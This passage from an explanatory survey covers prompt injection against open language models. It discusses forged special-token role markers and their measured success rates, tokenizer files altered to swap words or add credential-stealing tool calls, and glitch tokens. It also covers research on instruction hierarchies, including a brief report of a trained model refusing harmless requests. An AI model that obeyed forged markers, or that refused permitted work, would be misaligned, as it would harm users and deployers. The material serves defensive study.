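A hub could instead search for templates that both test the user's words and add an instruction. Fogel and colleagues say such a scanner would have caught both of their altered files, but acknowledge that a capable attacker could disguise the pattern. They don't report how many harmless templates it would flag.

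Deployers can avoid much of this risk by using the original publisher's template instead of the one in a re-publisher's file. llama.cpp's server, for example, can load a template from a separate file. This works only if the original template runs correctly in that engine, and people edit templates partly because some originals don't.

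## Special tokens: markers with a reserved number

Even a harmless chat template puts the publisher's markers and the user's words in the same text, as characters. Many of the markers are special tokens, which have reserved numbers. If an email or web page contains the characters of a marker, the tokenizer's settings determine whether the model receives them as a real boundary or as ordinary text.

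### One text, two encodings

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. By default, the model's tokenizer turns the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the single number 32001. With another setting, it turns the same characters into six ordinary numbers, which stand for punctuation and pieces of the word "assistant".

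Both versions turn back into the same text. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that the request, the text on the server and the log therefore look identical either way. The model still receives different inputs, because each number has its own vector, a list of values learned in training. An attacker who writes a web page chooses its characters, but only the server's operator controls which numbers they become.

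Some formats marked messages with ordinary text instead of reserved tokens. In an earlier Mistral format, each marker for a user's message took roughly three tokens, according to the company's documentation. Mistral then moved to reserved control tokens, which take up less space and which it says make models more robust against prompt injection. Control tokens can provide that protection only if a user's text cannot produce them.

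### Commands mixed with data

Databases had this problem long before language models did. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for data, such as the name on a web form. If the website pastes that text into its own command, the database runs the result. The usual remedy is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database can't treat any of the data as a command.

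OpenAI drew the same comparison when it published ChatML in March 2023. Its documentation, which Rickard reproduced at the time, mainly showed a conversation as a list, with each marker as a separate item from the text. OpenAI also showed the conversation as one raw string, but labelled that version "unsafe" and warned that it "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax", much as SQL injection does. Jinja chat templates, the convention that spread among open models, produce a single string, which is the format OpenAI had warned about.

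The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the warning in 2024, a year after the security researcher Nicholas Carlini found that an end-of-text marker in a message could disrupt a chatbot. Carlini guessed that the chatbot's software stopped only at the end-of-conversation marker, while the model also recognized the end-of-document marker. *Token Injection*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, described special tokens in text crashing inference servers. One server may handle hundreds of users, so a crash can affect people other than the sender.

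Safe encoding prevents an attacker from forging a reserved token, but a language model reads everything it receives and may still follow instructions the attacker writes in plain English. The comparison with SQL doesn't hold here, because a database won't execute data it receives separately from the query.

### What tokenizers do by default

The main libraries have different defaults. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the company's library turns the text of a special token into its reserved number unless the developer sets `split_special_tokens=True`, an option available since August 2023. OpenAI's tiktoken library stops with an error, and the developer has to choose whether to treat the marker as special or as ordinary text.

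Stopping with an error is safer, but it also blocks people who mean no harm. *Add allowed and disallowed special arguments to BaseOpenAI*, a change to the application framework LangChain, let developers bypass the error because it was interrupting queries. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the coding company Sourcegraph, a user couldn't give an assistant files from a course on language models because the files discussed special tokens. The user was told that the block was intended to prevent prompt injection.

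Alibaba's Qwen team started with a third default, treating the markers as ordinary text. Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note about the Qwen-7B models, calls this "the correct one" but explains that it conflicted with "(albeit unsafe) practice in the community" and made more work for developers. The team therefore reversed the default in *refactor tokenization and update readme*, which tells users that protection against injection is now off by default. Qwen's own code for formatting conversations still encoded the messages safely, so the new risk fell on developers who used the tokenizer directly.

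Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, checked how widespread the unsafe default is. From the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub, they tested the 256 that had a chat template, suitable markers and a tokenizer they could load without running the publisher's code. All 256 tokenizers turned marker text in a user's message into a reserved token by default. The same problem occurred in 99.6% of cases through Hugging Face's function for applying a chat template, which Willison had hoped would handle this correctly. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM 0.11.0 also passes on forged markers as reserved tokens, in both user messages and tool results.

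llama.cpp's newer template engine can keep a record of which parts of the text came from the user. An application can then interpret markers in the template's parts and treat the user's parts as ordinary text. Some templates don't work properly this way. If a template builds a marker from the role name in the message, for instance, the engine counts that name as user input and the application may not recognize the marker.

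### What the reserved number is worth to an attacker

These defaults matter only if models respond differently to a reserved token than to the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues measured the difference on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark in which an agent reads a simulated tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The instruction is to use a harmful tool in "direct harm" cases and to send the user's data elsewhere in "data stealing" cases. The attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool the attacker wants used.

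The researchers put forged markers around the instruction to make it look like a new system message, and encoded the markers in two ways. They tested models from four families with unrelated tokenizers, using 400 cases of each attack type per model. Because the inference engine's results varied slightly between identical runs, they ran each configuration three to five times and accepted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run.

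Splitting a marker into ordinary tokens also makes the prompt longer, here by between 7 and 33 tokens, and unusual splitting can affect a model's behaviour by itself. As a control, the researchers kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt had the same number of tokens. They call the difference the identity gap:

identity gap = attack success with reserved tokens − attack success without them, at equal token count

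In the direct-harm cases, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 98.2% of the time with the reserved tokens and 97.8% with the extra tokens added, so the added length made little difference. With the same text in ordinary tokens, success fell to 39.7%, from about 391 of the 400 cases to about 159.

| Model | Attack type | Reserved tokens, equal length | Ordinary tokens | No forged markers | Identity gap (points) |
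|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| | Data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| | Data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| | Data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
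| | Data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

For Llama and Seed-OSS, forged markers without their reserved numbers helped the attacker less than plain role labels did with the same instruction. But for Qwen3-8B, encoding the markers as ordinary tokens only reduced direct-harm success from 83.4% to 75.3%, so most of the benefit to the attacker came from the visible text.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts, and it seems to infer from the text that a new turn has begun. When the researchers turned the reasoning off, the attack succeeded slightly more often with reserved tokens, but its success rate with ordinary tokens dropped to 35.8%. This widened the gap to about 50 percentage points, close to the gaps for the other model families.

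The large gaps are well established. Llama's direct-harm gap stayed above 50 points in every repeat, including one with a different inference engine and two with different forged messages. The 8-point gap for Qwen3-8B is less certain. In two more samples of 400 cases it was 5 and 7 points and not significant in every run, although it was 7 points and significant across all 510 benchmark cases. With other forged messages it ranged from about zero to 19 points, so a single figure for Qwen3-8B is not very informative.

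Zhan and colleagues also used AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete whole tasks. Fewer attacks succeed there, so the gaps in percentage points are smaller: 10.3 for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B over 409 pairs of user task and attack. The relative reduction can still be large. On banking tasks, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell by about two-thirds, from 19.1% to 6.7%.

### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

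Earlier in 2026, Deng and colleagues made nearly the same comparison on Qwen3-8B. When they split the role markers into single characters, the probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag rather than on special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues argue that this measure had no room to show an effect. They applied it to their own data, keeping only cases where, as in the earlier study, the attack with forged markers worked and the plain version failed. Qwen3-8B's probability was above 99% in every case and barely moved, as Deng and colleagues had found. Llama's fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. Applying the same selection to the main experiment mostly made the gaps larger, so the selection of cases wasn't the cause.

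The same splitting rule lowered the attack's actual success rate on Qwen3-8B by 54 points, even though the probability hardly changed. The way Zhan and colleagues measured the probability probably explains much of the disagreement. They wrote the beginning of a tool call for the model and looked only at which tool it would name next. In normal use, the model may reason first and then call no tool at all, and their measurement misses attacks that fail this way.

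### How a marker gets its authority

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant by training it further on conversations in the publisher's chat format. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reserved markers appear only at genuine boundaries during this training, so the model learns that a marker means a new turn with new instructions. A forged marker with the same number then gives the model the same signal.

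The researchers tested this on three pairs of base and tuned models. Base models don't end their turns, so they couldn't count successful attacks and instead compared each model's raw scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. Reserved tokens shifted the scores towards the attacker's tool by 7.82 in the tuned Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in its base version. The shifts were 0.68 (tuned) and −0.46 (base) for Qwen3-8B, and 0.33 (tuned) and −2.60 (base) for Seed-OSS-36B. Tuning strengthened the preference for reserved markers in every pair, and none of the base models clearly had one.

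Another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B kept every token in place but changed the vector at each marker's position. Replacing it with the average vector of the marker's ordinary pieces cut direct-harm success from 98.2% to 58.4%. Replacing it with the vector of another reserved token left success at 96.1%. The model seems to have learned something about reserved tokens in general, beyond the meaning of this marker.

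The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three pairs in two families. The score differences also don't predict how much the marker helps an attacker. Seed-OSS-36B had the smallest shift among the tuned models but an identity gap of 59 points in the direct-harm cases. The researchers used Qwen's notation for tool calls with every model, which may have distorted the result for Seed-OSS.

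### When the reserved number matters less

Yang and colleagues got a more mixed result with five models, including the newer Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. The models did simple language tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive, and the text contained the attacker's instruction. When the system message only described the task, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved tokens and 92.8% without them. The instruction with no marker succeeded about 62% of the time. By this measure, the marker's appearance added about 30 points and its reserved number only 7 more.

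The reserved number mattered much more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this one-sentence warning cut the plain instruction's success rate to 4.1%, but the forged turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Removing the reserved tokens lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0% on Llama and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. The warning stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma 4 and none on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with or without reserved tokens.

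The two studies are more consistent than their headline numbers suggest. A model that readily obeys any instruction in its input will obey an attacker's without a forged boundary. Zhan and colleagues put the attacker's instruction in a tool result, where most of the models were more likely to ignore it, and a convincing boundary made more difference. Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested, had a gap of about 50 points in each once something else made the model resist.

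### The splitting option and the markers it misses

Turning on `split_special_tokens` is the standard mitigation, but it splits only tokens that the publisher's configuration declares special. Many publishers give the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning their own numbers without declaring them special, so the option leaves those markers whole. A likely reason is that software often removes special tokens from a model's output, and applications need the tool-call markers to detect tool calls.

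Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that had a template and a tokenizer they could load without custom code. These models had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations between them. In 33 configurations, covering 255 models, the option left at least one tool or reasoning marker intact, and the median was four. Yang and colleagues, who counted any marker that the chat template writes, found the problem in 56.6% of their 256 tokenizers. It varied a lot between publishers:

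| Publisher | Tokenizers checked | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| NVIDIA | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |

A deployer who turns on the option gets no error or warning about the markers it misses. Those markers also surround the material that agents fetch from outside, where a stranger's text is most likely to enter.

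Forging them is a weaker attack than forging a system message. When Zhan and colleagues used only the missed markers, direct-harm success with reserved tokens was 18 to 51 points lower than with a forged system message. The identity gap was still 9 to 20 points on all four models they tested this way. In Yang and colleagues' study, averaged over two models, a forged tool result succeeded 33.1% of the time by default and 7.4% without reserved tokens. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B.

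Both groups propose the remedy that worked for databases. The server encodes the messages with a copy of the tokenizer that can't produce reserved numbers, so only the template's own markers receive those numbers. This covers every marker, whether or not the publisher declared it special, and leaves the weights unchanged. However, it requires the server to track which parts of the prompt are trusted.

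Ordinary use seems to suffer little. On prompts without attacks, Yang and colleagues' method produced exactly the same tokens as the standard one. Zhan and colleagues found no significant loss on 57 ordinary agent tasks, although their test could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points. Deleting marker text from messages is simpler but damages legitimate content. On 200 questions about text that contained markers, models answered 2.2% correctly after deletion, 8.5% with the default encoding, and 59.9% with the separate encoding. The default scored low partly because a model copying a marker may end its own turn.

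Separate encoding can also help an attacker. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it raised the success rate of a forged system message from 46.9% to 68.0%. The forged marker no longer ended the user's turn, so the attacker's words stayed inside a turn that the model tended to obey. Zhan and colleagues also found that a determined attacker can regain much of the success that this kind of defence removes.

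### Tokens the model never learned

Some tokens have a number and a vector but received little or no training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these tokens under-trained and reserve "untrained" for those that clearly never appeared in the model's training data. Under-trained tokens arise because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset. A string that is common in that dataset gets its own token, even if it almost never appears in the model's training data.

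Such tokens are often called glitch tokens, because a model that reads one may invent things or produce garbled text. Land and Bartolo also warn that these tokens could help people get around a model's safety training by pushing the model into situations its training didn't cover. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers who built GlitchProber, a detection tool, found that glitch tokens markedly change a model's attention patterns and the activity of its middle layers.

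Publishers also leave some reserved tokens unused on purpose. Qwen-7B came with 205 spare tokens, so developers who train the model further can add their own markers without enlarging the vocabulary. Until a spare token is trained this way, it has no agreed meaning, and nobody can confidently predict how the model will react to it.

After Qwen changed its tokenizer to accept special tokens in ordinary text by default, anyone who typed the name of a spare token would send its reserved number to the model. In the same change, the team gave the spare tokens more unusual names to limit the effect of the new default, according to a comment in the code. Unusual names make accidental use less likely, but they don't stop deliberate use by someone who reads the list in the repository.

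*GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing glitch tokens without retraining the model, by changing how the tokenizer splits the affected text.

### Altered tokenizer files

All the defences above depend on the tokenizer file being the one the publisher released. Someone who can edit it doesn't have to forge a marker, because the file controls how text is converted to numbers and back.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, demonstrated this with a small language model in *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*. An altered file makes the model receive "allow" where the user wrote "deny". The same kind of change can corrupt the output, so that the user sees the wrong word even though the model's answer was right. The attacker needs permission to change the file in the repository or the copy on the user's computer.

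*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) extended the idea to agents. Divyanshu works at HiddenLayer, the company that found the flaw in Hugging Face's conversion service. Three demonstrations each changed one entry in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4. One change sent web requests through another server, another replaced a harmless command with a destructive one, and the third added a second tool call to every call the model made. The added call sent passwords and other secrets off the machine while the user's request finished normally.

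An altered chat template works only if the model follows the instruction it adds. But these tokenizer changes act after the model has chosen its output, so better training or a stronger system message wouldn't prevent their effects. The method works with safetensors, ONNX and GGUF models. It also survives fine-tuning, because further training normally keeps the existing vocabulary. One altered file could therefore affect many later models, and NVIDIA notes that hundreds of models may share a tokenizer.

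Both sources show that such attacks are possible, but neither reports one on real users. As with chat templates, an attacker could usually replace the weights instead, but editing a text file is far easier. Divyanshu adds that security checks mostly look for malicious code, leaked secrets or changes to the model itself.

A simple consistency check would catch only some of these changes. NVIDIA points out that each string should have exactly one number, and that common tokenizer software doesn't enforce this. Enforcing this rule would catch the "deny" example, where two words share a number, but not a change that replaces one string with another unique string.

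Comparing the file with the original is more reliable. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation among the risks of downloaded models and recommends signatures and hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes whenever the file does. NVIDIA advises checking the file when the program runs, since an attacker might alter the stored copy after an earlier check. It also advises logging token numbers as well as text. An investigator with only the text would see that a user wrote "deny" but not that the model received "allow".

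## Roles: whose instructions the model should follow

With an unaltered tokenizer and genuine markers, a model can tell where each message begins and which role sent it. The senders may still want different things. Chat software uses some or all of these roles:

| Role | Who writes the message | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model's provider or the deployer | Standing rules, safety limits, descriptions of tools |
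| Developer | Whoever built the application | Instructions for one product |
| User | The person using the application | Requests and questions |
| Assistant | The model | Replies and calls to tools |
| Tool | A program the model called | Search results, files, web pages |

The meaning of "system" shifted between two OpenAI papers. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wrote that only an application's developer could supply system messages. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) assign the system message to the model's provider and rank a separate developer message below it. On a hosted service, the provider can keep the top role for itself. But whoever runs a downloaded model controls every role, so the ranking can't stop them from overriding the publisher's rules.

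### How the names spread

Early language models had no roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that a model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?" People therefore wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced these words with formal markers that software inserts, and they added more roles as engineering needs arose, without an overall plan.

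The role names became a convention through OpenAI's programming interface. From March 2023, applications sent the models behind ChatGPT a list of messages, each labelled system, user or assistant. Open-model software accepted the same kind of list so that developers could switch models without rewriting their applications. vLLM, for example, calls its version an OpenAI-compatible server. OpenAI later added the developer role, which its open gpt-oss models also use.

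Training data now reinforce the convention. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), much of the training text consists of conversations already divided into roles, in which the model almost always obeys the system message. New models can therefore learn the ranking even if nobody designed the data to teach it.

### Label, marker and authority

"The system role" can mean a label in the list that an application sends, a marker that the chat template writes into the text, or a rank that the model learned in training. The application's programmer controls the label, the template's author controls the marker, and whoever trained the model determines the rank. Each can exist without the others.

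An application can send a message labelled "system" to Gemma 3, a model family from Google, but the template has no marker for system messages and adds the text to the user's turn. Llama-3.1-8B has both the label and the marker, but Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that it followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts with the user.

A model can also follow a ranking that is not based on roles. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) wrote a priority number next to each instruction and told the model to follow the one with the lower number. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning on, obeyed this rule in 98.5% of the replies that followed one of the instructions, or 87.1% if replies that followed neither count as failures.

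### A conflict over language

Suppose the system message says to always answer in English, the user asks for French, and a web page that the model fetches says to answer in Spanish. Guo and colleagues give a rule for such cases. It starts with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If role *i* allows the replies in the set Cᵢ, then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

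| Role | Asks for | Replies still allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System | English | Those in English |
| User | French | Those in English, because none is also in French |
| Tool | Spanish | Those in English |

The answer depends on how firm the system message is. If it says to use English unless the user prefers another language, a French reply satisfies both the system message and the user. Wallace and colleagues call a user request that is compatible with the system message "aligned". In their example, a user may ask a car-selling chatbot to speak Spanish but not to become a gardening assistant.

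If neither the system message nor the user mentions a language, the web page's instruction to use Spanish conflicts with nothing, so the rule oddly has the model follow it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by training their model to ignore every instruction it met while browsing or using tools. Besides ranking sources, the model has to learn to treat some of them only as information and never follow instructions they contain.

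One message can also contain several requests. Suppose the system message requires English, and the user asks for French and for fewer than 100 words. A model that applies the rule literally ignores both requests, because no English reply satisfies the user's whole message. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits messages into single instructions and weights each by its role. With weights of 1,000 for system, 100 for user and 10 for tool instructions, a short English reply scores 1,100 and a short French one 200. The model therefore answers in English but keeps to the word limit.

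Models don't always follow the intended order of priority. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 instruction conflicts, five times each. On average, the models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's task over a tool result in 69.6%. The 13 open-weight configurations averaged 78.6% and 55.5%.

The models were particularly weak at resisting tool results that tried to change the language of the reply. They resisted only 45.9% of these, compared with 94.0% of those that tried to make them close other people's support tickets. Some of that difference may be sensible, since a reply in the wrong language does less damage. A detailed warning about tool results raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%, while Gemma 4 31B reached 99.5%. Open models can evidently resist such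 instructions well, but a deployer can't assume that a particular one will.

### Models that lack a role

| Family | How it handles roles |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Has separate system and developer messages, and OpenAI trained it to rank them in that order, above the user |
| Qwen 3 | Accepts a system message anywhere in the conversation |
| Qwen 3.5 | Rejects a system message that is not first |
| Llama 3.1 | Has a system role, which the 8-billion-parameter model mostly overrides in favour of the user |
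| Gemma 3 | Adds system text to the user's turn and has no tool role |

When a template merges the system message into the user's turn, the model's input doesn't reliably show which words came from the deployer, because a user could write the same words in the same place. Training can't restore this missing information. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested pairs of conflicting instructions, first split between the system message and the user message, then together in one user message. For Gemma 3 27B, the results differed by only 2 percentage points, as one would expect if the template produces nearly the same text in both cases.

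A missing tool role is more dangerous for agents. Gemma 3 doesn't have one, so Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) couldn't run the tool part of their experiment on it in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. If an application puts tool results in the user's turn instead, text from a stranger's web page reaches the model marked as the user's.

Merging the developer's message into the system message does less harm, because both normally come from trusted parties. The model then settles conflicts between them mostly by order. When Laddha and colleagues put an operator's policy and a repository's settings in one system message, models followed the first line between 64% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Following the first line gives the right result only if the template puts the more important text first. But keeping the roles apart doesn't guarantee a better outcome. When Guo and colleagues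 trained GPT-5-Mini on role conflicts, its score on system–developer conflicts stayed at 86%, while its scores on conflicts with the user rose to 95%.

The restriction in Qwen 3.5's template also stops deployers who might want to repeat a policy late in a long conversation. On Qwen 3, sending the policy after the competing instruction instead of before it raised the policy's success rate by 20 to 48 points, though the model followed the policy in most conflicts in only three of ten configurations.

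### Training a ranking

The idea of training models to rank instructions dates from April 2024, when Wallace and colleagues argued that prompt injection works because models give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow higher-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones, using two kinds of synthetic example. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and spread the pieces over different roles. The model had to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it had to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The paper reports a 63% improvement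 in protecting the system message from extraction, and an improvement of over 30% against jailbreaks, which were left out of the training data. The model also refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI then used the idea in GPT-4o-mini. In July 2024, Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the approach had little effect on common prompt injections. Rehberger advised developers not to rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

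Later training by Guo and colleagues worked better. One model invented attacks on GPT-5-Mini during training, and short programs checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-ranked rule. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attempt in eight still succeeded. The trained model did slightly worse on ordinary conversations, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

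### Does the system role carry authority?

A model might obey the system message because of the message's role, because it came first, or because it sounded like a policy. Two studies from 2026 tried to separate these causes in open models.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues published theirs in August. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as JSON and plain prose, and gave each of eight models 114,800 prompts. All the models followed at least 94% of the instructions when nothing conflicted with them. The researchers then measured how often a model followed the system's instruction against the user's, and subtracted how often it followed the same instruction when both were in one user message:

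| Model | Effect of the system role (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

They call the last three models "anti-hierarchy" because giving an instruction the system role made those models less likely to follow it. The weakness doesn't seem to come from a failure to represent the conflict. They could predict which side would win with 97% accuracy from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity just before it replied, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and its wording alone. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had already found signs that the same model detects conflicts between system and user instructions but seldom follows the system's. The model responded much more to a claim that most professionals agreed with an instruction than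 to the system role.

The October study by Laddha and colleagues suggests another explanation for the negative results. It covered nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 models in the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most of them tested with reasoning both on and off. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. In one trial, five sources each specified a different capitalization style for the same field names, and Qwen3-8B followed the one in the tool result.

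Models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. Balp-Straffon and colleagues changed the role and split the message at the same time, so some of their "anti-hierarchy" effect may come from the split. The two studies can't settle this, because Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama or Qwen 2.5.

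The families also differed in how much order mattered. The table counts only replies that followed one of the competing instructions:

| Family | Later message wins, if neither is the operator's | Operator's policy wins, if sent first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

The gpt-oss result fits OpenAI's training, which taught these models to rank roles. The result looks weaker when the count includes replies in which the model did nothing, with gpt-oss-120b following the policy 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%.

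Most surprisingly, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when the same words, labelled as a policy, were at the start of a user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points and appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This doesn't show that the role itself caused the drop, because the templates also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to them. The drop never appeared in formatting tasks, which had no such tools, and on gpt-oss the developer role helped by 11 to 14 points in those tasks.

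Most of the instructions in this study were artificial and one line long. The results are a good reason to test where a policy works best, but they don't support moving every policy into the user's turn. At most 2.9% of replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged, so users are unlikely to get a warning.

### Text that sounds like a role

Ye and colleagues argued in March 2026 that models recognize a role mainly by how its text sounds. They placed the same web passages between different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect.

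The researchers then gave the probe real user messages between tool markers. Across four models, it assigned these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool text. The later a passage came in the input, the lower the probability the probe gave it of being a system message, even when the researchers inserted system markers around it.

These readings also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly. In another experiment, attack text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. Rewriting the same argument in a different style cut that to 10%. All six models in the main imitation test came from OpenAI, so the size of the effect may differ in other model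 families.

Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that role boundaries don't exist inside the model. In a June study, Chen and colleagues kept the text identical and changed only its role. They inserted a wrong statement into a model's reasoning, asked the model to check its work, and then repeated the statement as a user message, a tool result or a note in the system message.

In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, each tested on 30 problems, the best choice of role made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the wrong statement in 17% of maths problems when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning and in 70% when it also appeared as a system note. Repeating the statement within the reasoning barely raised the rate. Putting it in a wrapper with no role raised the rate to 40%, so the system note added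 another 30 points, though part of that gain came from the word "memory" in the note's tag.

This experiment tested how models check claims, not how they handle conflicting orders, and the researchers chose problems on which the models had failed to correct themselves. Still, the result is hard to explain if roles have no effect. The role seems to matter when the text's style doesn't already suggest a different role.

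### Markers or style

Zhan and colleagues found that in three of four model families, most of a forged boundary's effect came from the markers' reserved numbers (the identity gap). This seems to contradict the claim that style dominates, but the two groups don't clearly disagree about any model, because the only family both tested is Qwen 3, the exception in Zhan and colleagues' results. When Zhan and colleagues encoded the markers as ordinary text and capitalized one letter in each, the attack lost 39 points on Qwen3-8B but less than 10 on the other models.

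The two studies also measured different things. Zhan and colleagues changed how a false boundary was encoded and kept the words the same, while Ye and colleagues changed the words between real boundaries. A model could treat a reserved marker as strong evidence that a new turn has begun and still mistake a command in a tool result for the user's because it sounds like something the user would write.

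Both findings can therefore hold, for different models and even for the same one. The simplest explanation is that models combine several clues (markers, style, position and plain statements about who is speaking) and that training determines how much each one counts. The balance can also change within a model. Qwen3-8B relied much more on reserved numbers once the researchers turned its reasoning off. To test this explanation, researchers would need to run Ye and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5, and Zhan and colleagues' comparison on gpt-oss.

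### Separating instructions from data

The proposed defences act at different points between the application and the model. Only some of them need other people's software to change:

| Defence | What has to change | New convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on conflicts between existing roles | Weights | No |
| Mark outside text as untrusted within the prompt | Application or template | No |
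| Resolve conflicts in separate software before the model answers | Application | No |
| Keep outside data away from the part of the program that chooses actions | Application | No |
| Add another role or level | Weights, template and interface | Yes |
| Give every token a signal for its level | Weights, model code, template and engine | Yes |
| Use separate tokens for instructions and data | Weights, tokenizer and engine | Yes |

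Training is the easiest to distribute, because the publisher can release new weights in the same files. Ye and colleagues object that training mostly teaches models to recognize known attacks, which would explain why models with excellent benchmark scores still fail against people who keep trying. Guo and colleagues' model did improve on attacks it hadn't trained on, so it learned something more general than a list of known attacks, but the remaining failures show that the objection is still partly right.

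The separate software in *Hierarchical Alignment* lets a deployer inspect which instructions it dropped. However, it slows each answer and depends on another model to detect when two instructions conflict. *Hierarchical Alignment* therefore also uses it to produce training examples, so that the finished model can work without the software.

A new role name in ChatML has no rank until a model learns one, even though adding the name only requires writing ordinary text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains five levels and reports that earlier published methods stopped at three or four. If each publisher chose its own five levels, an application written for one model would give messages the wrong authority on another.

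The architectural defences conflict more directly with current practice. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a design with a separate learned vector, or embedding, for each level of the hierarchy. Text on a web page can be written in the user's style, but it can't change the vector that the server attaches to its tokens. Like separate encoding, this requires the engine to track where each part of the prompt came from, which llama.cpp's newer template engine already partly does. The model would still need the extra vectors and training to use them, and every engine that runs it would need matching code.

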